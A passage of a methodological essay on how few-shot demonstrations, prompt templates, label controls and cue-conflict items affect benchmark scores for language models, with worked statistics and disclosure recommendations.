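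Cheng and colleagues also replaced half the text of the examples with "XXX", and in most settings the Qwen2.5 models did about as well as before. Some weaker or older models, including Llama 2, solved more problems with examples, even after the correction. However, the correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the test author's view of what counts, as it can when a model has to recognise a property, so a strong model has less to learn from examples.

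For text classification, examples seem to help a little more. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none. GPT-5.2 usually gained 1–3% from the examples, but 3.9% on a test of sarcasm. Qwen3-8B often gained over 10%, although it lost 4.3% on one task. GPT-5.2 may have gained more on sarcasm because the examples showed what the dataset's creators counted as sarcasm, or because they revealed an unrelated cue. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The results in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* vary as much between models. Scores for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed with the number of examples, while Llama 4 Scout did best with none.

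Examples can also greatly reduce a strong model's accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a covenant not to sue. With examples in the prompt, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses. On a subset of 154, it got 83 right (53.9%) with the examples and 143 right (92.9%) without them. The prompt without examples still described the task. This is one task and one prompt, but the gap is much too large to be luck. Anyone who had only the score with examples would have concluded that GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise these clauses.

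Two studies of reasoning suggest why examples can hurt performance. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case in which the phrase "digits 1–8" appeared in both an example and the question. The example was about making two numbers as close as possible and the question was about divisibility by 22, but the model reused steps from the example. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in some settings. Length was probably the main cause, because the retrieved examples were much longer, and using fewer of them to match the original length restored accuracy to about 68%.

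### Examples chosen to resemble the test

A gain from examples can be hard to interpret, as a small study of school mathematics shows. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two AI tools could sort 12 tasks by the kind of thinking they demand from pupils, from recalling facts to "doing mathematics". Both tools received a written guide to the four categories. In the few-shot version they also received eight labelled examples, two for each category. With the examples, Gemini went from 7 correct to 8, and Coteach, a tool for teachers, went from 6 to 9.

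Fox and colleagues chose examples that were similar to the test tasks in mathematical content and demands. This is sensible for a teacher who wants good classifications, but it makes the results weaker evidence that a tool understands the categories, because the tool could give each task the label of the example it most resembled. Fox and colleagues also converted the guide to a different file format for the few-shot version, so the examples were not the only change.

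The gains could also be chance. With the examples, Gemini got two tasks right that it had previously got wrong, and one wrong that it had previously got right. Coteach improved on three tasks and got worse on none, but if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight. Coteach had also scored 9 out of 12 without examples seven weeks earlier. The examples may have helped, but 12 items are too few to establish that they did, let alone show why.

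### Examples that "zero-shot" doesn't exclude

A prompt labelled "zero-shot" can still contain solved examples, as the labelled writing samples in the authorship study showed. Another case is TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the benchmark zero-shot because no examples from the benchmark itself appear in the prompt. But the standard prompt opens with six other fixed questions and answers. Five are ordinary trivia, such as where the 1992 Olympics took place, and the sixth asks for the square root of banana, with "I have no comment" as the answer.

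The scoring counts "I have no comment" as true, whatever the question, so a model that gave that answer every time would score as perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative, and tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3.

| Text before the question | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Standard prompt with six solved examples | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
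| Instructions to be careful, then solved examples | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Three solved examples in the style of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The careful prompt, which told the model to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, doubled the share of true answers compared with no added text. The share of answers that were both true and informative didn't rise, so most of the apparent improvement in truthfulness came from noncommittal answers.

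GPT-3 did worse with the standard prompt than with no prompt, so the prompt's examples evidently didn't inflate the score. Part of this gap comes from how Lin and colleagues built the test. They discarded draft questions that the same model consistently answered correctly with the standard prompt, which left questions that were especially hard for the model with that prompt. On the 380 questions they didn't filter this way, the average truth scores were closer, at 0.284 with the standard prompt and 0.315 without it.

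The practice has continued since GPT-3. The documentation for EvalScope, a current tool for running *TruthfulQA*, gives the benchmark's default setting as "0-shot". But the sample prompt on the same page begins with the first of the six fixed questions, about human life expectancy in the United States. Readers have to check the prompt to know whether a model was given examples.

Leaving examples out of the prompt doesn't remove the effect of examples in the training data. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use the title phrase for training data that contains solved examples of the task being tested, whether or not it contains the test items themselves. If a model was trained on a thousand labelled film reviews, labelling another is not a new task for it, even if the prompt has no examples.

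One study compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets, some released before each model's training data was collected and some after. Models were much more likely to beat the majority baseline (always giving the most common label) on the older datasets. The researchers also asked models to produce training examples for each task, and treated success as evidence of contamination. Of the 51 combinations of model and dataset with no sign of contamination, only one did significantly better than the majority baseline, with or without demonstrations.

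This is good reason to suspect that contamination raised scores, but it doesn't show that uncontaminated models can't do new tasks. The models with the most datasets released after their training were also the oldest, so the less contaminated models also tended to be weaker. Direct evidence that contamination raises scores is mixed. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, beat LLaMA by 14.6% on film reviews, and Li and Flanigan found eight examples of that task in Alpaca's fine-tuning data. But Alpaca gained more, 24.2%, on a dataset for which they found no examples.

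Contamination is a greater risk for some recognition benchmarks than for others. Transcripts of well-known tests may appear in training data, clearly identified as tests, which could help a model recognise similar ones. Labels computed from a particular model's activations are harder to learn from training data, since published labels for one model may not be right for another.

### When the options give the answer away

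A multiple-choice test can contain cues even without solved examples, because the options narrow down the answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the options can help. The researchers gave six models definitions and asked for the word. If a model failed in all 21 attempts, they checked whether it could pick the word from four options. It usually could. In English, among failures with a clear result, models recognised about 11 words for every one they didn't.

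This looks like knowing a word but being unable to recall it, although a model could also choose the option that best fits the definition without having known the word beforehand. To test this, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a decoy, a wrong answer that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose the decoy 27.6% to 41.2% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They chose the correct word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the decoy. The researchers treat this difference as an upper limit on how much of the success came from knowing the word, because the correct word also fits the definition better than any decoy.

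They therefore based their main conclusion on a test without options. After a model had failed 21 times, they told it the first letter of the English word and let it try again. This raised its success rate by 50 points over another set of attempts without the letter, and a wrong letter lowered it. One model kept answering "isolationism" for a word that means acting without other countries. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" every time. Models given a first letter almost never invented words, so they can't simply have been building a word to fit. The researchers acknowledge that a model might still have been searching the words it knew for one that fit both the meaning and the letter, which is not quite the same as remembering the word it had failed to name.

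### Which claims need which prompt

The choice of prompt depends on what the score is supposed to support.

| Claim | Prompt needed |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the property from its training alone | Zero-shot |
| The model can learn to recognise it from k examples | k-shot, with zero-shot for comparison |
| The model can't recognise the property | Both |
| The model is better or worse at it than people are | The same help for both |

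A good zero-shot score is the right kind of evidence for the first claim, provided that neither the items nor the options reveal the answer. A few-shot score can't replace it, no matter how high it is, and even if the examples only elicited an ability the model already had. Researchers once used examples for practical help, but a written instruction and a scoring script that accepts different formats can often provide that help instead.

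The zero-shot score is the baseline for the second claim. Without it, a researcher might credit the examples with an ability the model already had, or fail to notice that they made the model perform worse.

The third claim needs the most evidence because a prompt can hide an ability whether or not it includes examples. The base models in Kadavath and colleagues' study seemed undecided about their own answers until the prompt included examples. GPT-5.4 seemed unable to classify contract clauses until the researchers removed the examples from the prompt. Failure with both kinds of prompt is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability, though it could still have misunderstood the task both times.

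Some properties can't be tested zero-shot. Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is sarcastic without giving it examples, but many of the labels in the neurofeedback experiments came from directions in the activations that have no name. The model can learn which direction the question is about only from labelled examples or feedback. To test these properties, researchers have to keep the examples and find another way to rule out the text as the source of the answer.

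## How can a test separate the property from the prompt?

When a test has to keep its demonstrations, researchers can find out what the demonstrations contribute by changing one thing about them and rerunning the model. In the sarcasm test, they could reassign the four answers, write "foo" instead of "yes", or move the exclamation marks. Each change rules out some explanations of a high score but not others.

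| Control | What stays the same | What the result means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Test items, instruction, scoring | A score above chance can't come from examples in the prompt | The model may misunderstand the task, and cues in the items remain |
| Shuffled labels | Example inputs, answer set, frequency of each answer | A drop suggests that the pairing of inputs and answers mattered | Some labels stay correct by luck, and contradictory examples may do harm of their own |
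| Arbitrary labels | Example inputs, and which of them share an answer | A score above chance means the model learned the grouping from the prompt | The model may group the inputs by a cue |
| Demonstrations from another task | Layout and approximate length | Any gain that remains comes from something general, such as the answer format | The model may apply the other task's rule |
| Prompt-only baseline | Demonstrations and test items | If the baseline matches the model, the text alone is enough for that score | A weak baseline misses cues, and a strong one may detect the property itself |
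| Crossed design | The number of items with each combination of cue and property | The effects of cue and property can be estimated separately | Rewriting items to fill the rare combinations may make them unnatural |
| Cue-conflict items | Demonstrations | The answers show which rule the model follows | The cue may simply be easier to detect than the property |

### Three sets of labels

The label controls are more informative together than alone. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, combined them to study models that classify pictures. In one task, the pictures were photographs from four equally common categories. The demonstrations came in three versions:

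- In the standard version, each picture had its true category name.
- In the shuffled version, the same names were there, but on the wrong pictures in many cases.
- In the remapped version, each category had an arbitrary name, such as "alpha", which it kept throughout the prompt.

Rostami also recorded the copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the last demonstration. A model that is always right will still repeat that label a quarter of the time, because there are four categories. Together, the measures distinguish three ways of answering.

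| How the model answers | Standard | Shuffled | Remapped | Copy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only what it learned in training | high | high | chance or lower | 25% |
| Learns from the demonstrations | high | lower | high | about 25% |
| Repeats the last label | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Three of the eleven open models that Rostami tested show how differently real models behave. For the scores with demonstrations, Rostami included 16 demonstrations in each prompt for the Qwen models and eight for SmolVLM.

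| Model | Standard, no demonstrations | Standard, with demonstrations | Remapped, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% | 73% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% | 44% | 35% |

SmolVLM-2B classified most photographs correctly after eight demonstrations but learned almost nothing from them. Qwen2-VL-7B learned the arbitrary names when it had enough demonstrations, scoring 31% with two, 57% with four and 72% with eight. A researcher who ran only the standard version would have seen fairly similar scores for the two models.

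The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell from 94% to 43% with the first demonstration, and it copied the demonstration's answer 83% of the time. If the demonstration and the test picture share a category a quarter of the time, copying can give the correct answer in at most 25% of trials. At least 58% of all answers must then be wrong copies, which leaves at most 42% correct, close to the 43% Rostami observed. Nearly all of the errors were therefore copies.

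With more demonstrations, the copy rate fell to between 35% and 42%, not far above the 25% expected from a model that never copies. Accuracy was still only 44–61%. Rostami attributes the whole decline to copying, but the evidence for this is much stronger with one demonstration than with several.

Larger models can show the same split between keeping an ability and learning a new rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, but its accuracy with arbitrary names rose as Rostami added examples.

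Both label controls need their own checks. Shuffling does nothing to a prompt with one demonstration, and may do little to a prompt with four. The four demonstrations in the sarcasm test have two answers of each kind, which can be arranged in six ways. One arrangement is the original, one reverses every label and might teach the model the opposite rule, and the other four leave half the labels correct. Because a single shuffle could produce any of these, researchers should average over many shuffles and record how many labels each one left correct.

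Arbitrary labels should give chance accuracy when there are no demonstrations, since nothing links the labels to the categories. In Rostami's main comparison, accuracy without demonstrations ranged from 8% to 50% across models and tasks (chance was 25%). Each test used only 25 pictures, so luck explains most of this range. The highest scores might also be because a model already associated some of the arbitrary words with some of the categories. Either way, a rise from 50% to 98% is weaker evidence of learning than a rise from 25% would be.

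Even a clear success with arbitrary labels doesn't show which feature the model learned. To address this, Rostami varied colour, size and position at random in a second task, on simple shapes. None of these could then reliably predict the label, so Qwen2-VL-7B's score of 98% is good evidence that it had learned to sort by shape.

### When the control does damage

Scrambled demonstrations can be worse than none, so subtracting the score with scrambled demonstrations from the score with intact ones can overestimate the benefit of demonstrations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model read a sequence such as "lamp river stone cloud lamp river" and had to continue it with "stone". The researchers tested it with nothing before the sequence, with two complete copying sequences before it, and with the words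 of those two sequences in scrambled order. The table gives averages over six sets of words.

| Model | Nothing in front | Two demonstrations | Scrambled demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 15.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 74.8% | 92.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia-1b | 83.1% | 89.0% | 44.5% |

For Pythia-1b, the demonstrations seem to add 44.5 points when the baseline is the scrambled prompt, but only 6 when it is the empty prompt. For Pythia-70m, the scrambled words helped as much as the real demonstrations. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their control "cannot separate the benefit of coherent demonstrations from the cost of scrambling". They scrambled words, not labels, so these figures don't measure the harm from shuffled labels. But the same doubt applies to shuffled labels, and the remedy is to report the scores for the real, altered and empty prompts instead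 of one difference.

Blank examples can also lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstration pictures with blank ones, accuracy at naming colours and shapes fell below the zero-shot level, as it had for counting.

The altered prompt may cause this harm because it is unlike anything the model has seen. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) tests this possibility in models that complete computer-aided design programs. Each program has a header about the intended design, and a wrong header makes the completions worse. The model may be following the wrong header, or any mismatch may disrupt it. To find out, the researchers trained a second model entirely on mismatched headers. This model is used to mismatches and could not learn what a header implies about the program. If wrong headers hurt only the original model, their content must matter. Few evaluators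 can train a second copy of a large language model, so both explanations usually remain possible when performance drops after shuffling.

Prompts with demonstrations are also longer than prompts without them. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) compared the activations of 12 models on a news-classification task under a zero-shot prompt, a few-shot prompt, and a prompt with random text of the same length in place of the demonstrations. The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. Random text changed the activations 11% to 79% as much as real demonstrations did, depending on the model. A researcher who trains a probe to distinguish two kinds of prompt therefore needs to match their lengths. Ovcharov measured the effect of random text on activations but not on accuracy, and notes that random text differs from real demonstrations in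 more than its content.

The text chosen for a control can also contain cues. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example. The researchers wanted to know whether a few of a model's components could do in-context learning on their own, so they replaced the activity of the rest with activity from another prompt, at first the next one in their file. In one set of prompts, the next prompt had the same sentences with the labels swapped, so the replacement pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In another set, the next prompt had different invented labels but grouped the sentences in the same way, so the replacement could only help. After the researchers switched to properly matched prompts, one of their results reversed, and one of the scores for a Qwen model fell from +0.49 to −0.28.

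Demonstrations from another task have a similar weakness, since a model may learn that task's rule and wrongly apply it to the test item. Even correct demonstrations of the right task can mislead. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) attributes this to examples whose text is of a different kind from the test item, which changes how the model interprets the context. If researchers replace the sarcasm demonstrations with grammar questions, they should use the same sort of everyday sentences to avoid changing the style along with the task.

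### What a simpler learner can do

R, the best score possible without recognising the property, is hard to calculate for a real test. A prompt-only baseline gives a lower estimate of it. In the sarcasm test, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Take the demonstrations exactly as they appear in the prompt.
2. Describe each sentence by simple features, such as its words, length and punctuation.
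3. Train a simple classifier to predict the answers from these features.
4. Run the classifier on the same test items as the language model.
5. Repeat with other sets of demonstrations and compare the average scores.

A classifier based on punctuation would fit the original four sentences perfectly. If it then scored 80% on the test, a language model's score of 82% would be little evidence that the model had recognised anything beyond punctuation.

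The number of examples the classifier should get depends on what the test is meant to show. Training it on the same few demonstrations shows what a simple learner could get from the prompt. With hundreds more examples, the test shows whether the text contains a cue, which matters because a language model may have already learned that cue. Singh and colleagues used both comparisons in their work on internal states. The first gives stronger grounds for doubting a high few-shot score.

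*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to probes. The researchers gave one baseline the text of the question, described by how often it uses each word and pair of words, plus features such as its length and the number of capital letters that begin words. Another baseline always chose the most common answer. They then calculated how much the activations add:

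added value = best probe score − best baseline score

If the probe reaches 84% and the baselines reach 60% and 79%, the activations add 5 points over the stronger baseline. If the probe's score is the best from many layers, some of those 5 points may be due to chance.

A baseline that fails proves little, since it may lack the feature that the language model uses. If the property is an internal state, a baseline that succeeds using only the text undermines the claim that the model had to examine its own state. With sarcasm, the evidence is in the text, so a successful baseline may have detected the property itself. A word-count classifier that treats "just love" together with "waiting" as a sign of sarcasm has learned something about it, unlike one that counts exclamation marks. Researchers should therefore check which features the baseline relies on.

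### Selectivity

A related control measures how well the same learner does on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed it for probes that read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A powerful probe can learn almost any labelling with enough training data, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's training more than what the activations represent.

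For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
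| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network does nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked two of ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

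The idea also works for prompts, but the random rule has to extend to the test items. If every sentence gets its own random label, no learner can predict the label of a new sentence. Accuracy on a balanced test will be about 50%, and selectivity will just be the score on the real task minus 50. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by assigning random labels to words, which recur. For the sarcasm test, a researcher could sort sentences into four topics, assign "yes" or "no" to each topic at random, and show one demonstration per topic.

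Suppose a model scores 85% on sarcasm and 80% on such topic rules. The 85% is then poor evidence that the model already had a concept of sarcasm, because it can score almost as high on a meaningless rule learned from four examples. If it scored only 55% on the topic rules, its success with sarcasm would be harder to explain as rule-learning from the prompt. The permuted probe labels that Singh and colleagues used serve a similar purpose.

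But low selectivity isn't always a fault. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers used prompts to get parts of speech from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points less than on real ones, and was the least selective they tried. That would suggest the probe was learning the task itself, but their other experiments suggested the reverse. They concluded that the probe may not do all the learning even when the labels are random, since the language model may be able to help.

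The two tasks may also differ in difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but has only one label in Hewitt and Liang's random task. Pure memorisation is the best strategy for the random task, but would not be enough for real language. The difference between the scores then partly reflects how different the tasks are.

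Random labels work best when they target a particular cue, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The researchers copied activations from points in a model's written reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict when this would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations from the same position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserved only the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the second control, so they had evidently detected more than position. The average difference was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B.

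### Estimating the cue and the property together

Cue-conflict items show which rule a model follows, and agreeing items, on which the cue and the property point to the same answer, make it possible to estimate how often. Suppose that on each item the model follows the property with probability a, follows the cue with probability b, and otherwise guesses between two answers. On agreeing items, both rules lead to the right answer, and so do half the guesses:

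accuracy on agreeing items = a + b + (1 − a − b)/2

On conflict items, following the cue leads to the wrong answer:

accuracy on conflict items = a + (1 − a − b)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves b. Adding them gives 1 + a. So

b = accuracy on agreeing items − accuracy on conflict items

a = accuracy on agreeing items + accuracy on conflict items − 1

Suppose a model gets 90% of the agreeing sentences right in the sarcasm test and 30% of the conflicting ones. Then it goes by punctuation on 60% of the items (b = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60), goes by sarcasm on 20% (a = 0.90 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.20), and guesses on the remaining 20%.

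The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A model that follows the property always gets the right answer, and one that follows the cue always gives the cue's answer.
- The probabilities a and b are the same on both kinds of item.
- Guesses are right half the time on both kinds, which holds for a model that favours "yes" only if each kind has as many "yes" items as "no" items.
- No other cue differs between the two kinds of item.

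The second assumption is the most doubtful, because a cue may affect a model's answer mainly when the model's confidence is low. Gupta and colleagues avoided this assumption in their study of hints. They measured separately how often correct hints changed a model's wrong answers and how often wrong hints changed its correct ones.

The formula for a also depends on the number of possible answers. With m answers, b is still the difference between the two accuracies, but

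a = (accuracy on agreeing items + (m − 1) × accuracy on conflict items − 1) / (m − 1)

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports average accuracies of 0.852 when a picture and its text agreed and 0.567 when they conflicted. The difference, 0.285, estimates b regardless of how many possible answers each question has. The estimate of a depends on that number, and would be 0.42 with two possible answers and 0.52 with four.

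### Checking the assumptions

Items without the cue, such as sentences with no final punctuation in the sarcasm test, can show whether the simple model holds. Where the language model would have followed the cue, it now has to guess, so its expected accuracy is (1 + a)/2, or 60% in the example. If its actual accuracy is 85%, it can detect sarcasm fairly well when the cue is absent. A low value of a shows that the language model seldom used the property when a cue was present, but doesn't measure how well it can recognise the property.

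*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) compares conflict items with neutral ones. In one conflict item, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must use only the glossary to complete "a word related to 'doctor' is". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". The neutral version replaces "doctor" with a word that has few associations and keeps the same two answers. Any difference in results between the versions must then come from the word itself, such as its meaning, length or frequency. The researchers averaged over several neutral words and adjusted for length and frequency.

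A second check is to remove the property and keep the cue. If the sarcasm model saw meaningless strings with an exclamation mark or a full stop, it should give the cue's answer (1 + b)/2 of the time, which is 80% in the example. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses both checks, with pictures that have an object and a texture. In some pictures the two match or conflict, and in others one of them is weakened.

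A model may also follow a cue because the property is harder to see. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) examined a well-known set of pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People identified the shapes correctly 78% of the time and the textures only 42% of the time. A model that usually answers with the shape may therefore do so just because the textures are unclear, not because it prefers shapes. The gap was smaller in the paper's own set, where people scored 99% on shapes and 87% on textures. The equivalent for sarcasm would be to check that people can recognise the sarcastic sentences that end in a full stop.

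### Where the model got the cue

A crossed design has every combination of property and cue in equal numbers. The format-by-context tests of evaluation awareness and the writer–subject experiments on activation control both work this way. For the sarcasm test, it means four kinds of sentence. The model described above would say "yes" at these rates if its guesses were evenly split:

| Sentence | Ends in "!" | Ends in "." |
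|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 90% | 30% |
| Sincere | 70% | 10% |

Changing the sentence from sincere to sarcastic raises the rate of "yes" by 20 points, whatever the punctuation, and changing the full stop to an exclamation mark raises it by 60. These are the same a and b as before. If the two effects don't simply add, for example because sarcasm matters only in sentences with a full stop, the simple model is wrong and one pair of numbers can't describe the result.

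The table doesn't show whether the model learned the punctuation rule from the demonstrations or has associated exclamation marks with sarcasm since training. To find out, a researcher can add a second version of the prompt, in which the two sarcastic examples end in full stops and the two sincere ones in exclamation marks. If the model gets its rule from the prompt, the effect of punctuation should reverse.

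Let b₁ be the effect of an exclamation mark after the original demonstrations and b₂ its effect after the altered ones. If the two sources simply add up, then

effect learned from the prompt = (b₁ − b₂)/2

effect present anyway = (b₁ + b₂)/2

With b₁ = 0.60 and b₂ = −0.40, the prompt accounts for 0.50 and the model's existing association for 0.10. With b₁ = 0.60 and b₂ = 0.50, the prompt accounts for 0.05 and the existing association for 0.55. The model relies on punctuation in both cases, but different demonstrations would substantially change that reliance only in the first.

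Such estimates need more conflict items than most tests contain. Both a and b have a standard error of

√(A(1 − A)/n_A + C(1 − C)/n_C)

where A and C are the accuracies on agreeing and conflict items and n_A and n_C are the numbers of each. With 100 of each and the accuracies above, the 95% interval for a is 0.20 ± 0.11. With 480 agreeing items and 20 conflicting ones, it is 0.20 ± 0.20, so the test can hardly tell whether the model uses sarcasm at all.

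### One prompt is one draw

All of these calculations treat the demonstrations as fixed. But a researcher who draws four sentences at random could have drawn four others, and the score might have been quite different. If the claim is about demonstrations of a certain kind, each set is one draw from a large pool.

Suppose a researcher uses D sets of demonstrations and tests the model on the same N items after each. Let p be the average accuracy and s the standard deviation of accuracy from one set to another. The variance of the average score is then roughly

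variance = s²/D + p(1 − p)/N

The first term of the variance is uncertainty about the demonstrations, and the second is uncertainty about the test items. With s = 0.08, p = 0.75 and N = 500, the variance with one draw is 0.0064 + 0.000375 = 0.006775. Its square root is 0.082, so the 95% interval is about ±16 points. With 16 draws, the variance is 0.0004 + 0.000375 = 0.000775, and the interval is about ±5.5 points.

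In the first case, going from 500 test items to 5,000 with a single set of demonstrations would narrow the interval only from ±16.1 to ±15.7 points. Papers that calculate an interval from the number of items alone would report ±3.8 points for 500 items.

Newer models may need fewer draws. In *Order Matters*, replacing the demonstrations changed accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. At that value, one draw gives an interval of about ±6 points and 16 draws give about ±4. But a researcher has to try several sets to estimate s for a new test, and two or three are too few for a reliable estimate. The formula also assumes that the researcher drew the sets at random, so it doesn't cover a set chosen because it worked well.

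When comparing two conditions, such as intact and shuffled labels, it's best to use the same sets of example sentences and the same test items in both. The researcher can then calculate the difference in score for each set and see how much those differences vary. An unusually helpful set of sentences tends to raise both scores, so its effect partly cancels out in the difference.

### Choosing the prompt by its score

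Researchers often try several prompts and report the best score. If a model guesses on a yes-or-no test with 100 items, each prompt has an expected score of 50% and a standard error of 5 points. If the researcher tries 12 prompts and the guesses are independent, the best score will be about 58% on average. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another removes this inflation.

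Testing a prompt on new items doesn't remove the help that the first set of items gave in choosing it. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that a "few-shot" result is misleading if the researchers used many labelled examples to choose the prompt. They studied what happens when the only labelled examples are the ones in the prompt.

"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on completing facts such as a person's birthplace. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had five examples and an average of 12 possible wordings for the prompt. One way the study chose a wording was cross-validation. For each wording, it hid the answer to one example, used the other four as demonstrations, and recorded the probability the model gave to the hidden answer. It repeated this for all five examples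 and chose the wording with the best average.

The wordings chosen this way scored 5–7 points below the best ones, which researchers could identify only with extra labelled data. They closed 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for choosing at random. It also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with the average wording.

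These models are old, and current ones may depend less on wording. But using labelled examples to choose a prompt still gives a model hidden help on a recognition benchmark. If a researcher uses 500 labelled transcripts to find the wording that best separates tests from real conversations, the final prompt reflects those labels even if it contains no demonstrations.

The layout of the examples also adds variation. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) studied templates, the fixed text and spacing around the examples. A template determines how to introduce the input and the answer, what goes between them, and what separates the examples. Combining a few ordinary options for each part gave 216 templates for film reviews alone.

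The researchers tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters on four classification datasets, usually with ten random templates and three sets of demonstrations. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of the scores was as much as 35% of their average. The best templates for one model were often not the best for another, even within the same family, and changing the demonstrations could also change which templates worked best. Comparing two models on a single template might therefore favour one by accident.

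Voronov and colleagues suggest averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised average accuracy and made it less dependent on the choice of template. This helps with layout but does not remove cues in the examples, because if both sarcastic sentences end in an exclamation mark, they do so in all 216 templates.

### What to disclose

Readers can judge whether a score reflects the property only if they know how the researchers built and chose the prompt. A report on a recognition benchmark should include:

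- the complete prompt, with every demonstration in order and any labelled sample, even if the test is called zero-shot
- how the researchers chose the demonstrations, wording and template, how many they tried, and which labelled items they used to choose
- how often each answer appears in the demonstrations and in the test
- accuracy for each answer separately, and the share of responses that the scoring script couldn't read
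- the zero-shot score, and the score of a prompt-only baseline with its features and number of training examples
- the cues the researchers looked for, with the accuracy and number of items for agreeing and conflict items
- the number of sets of demonstrations, and how much the score varied between them
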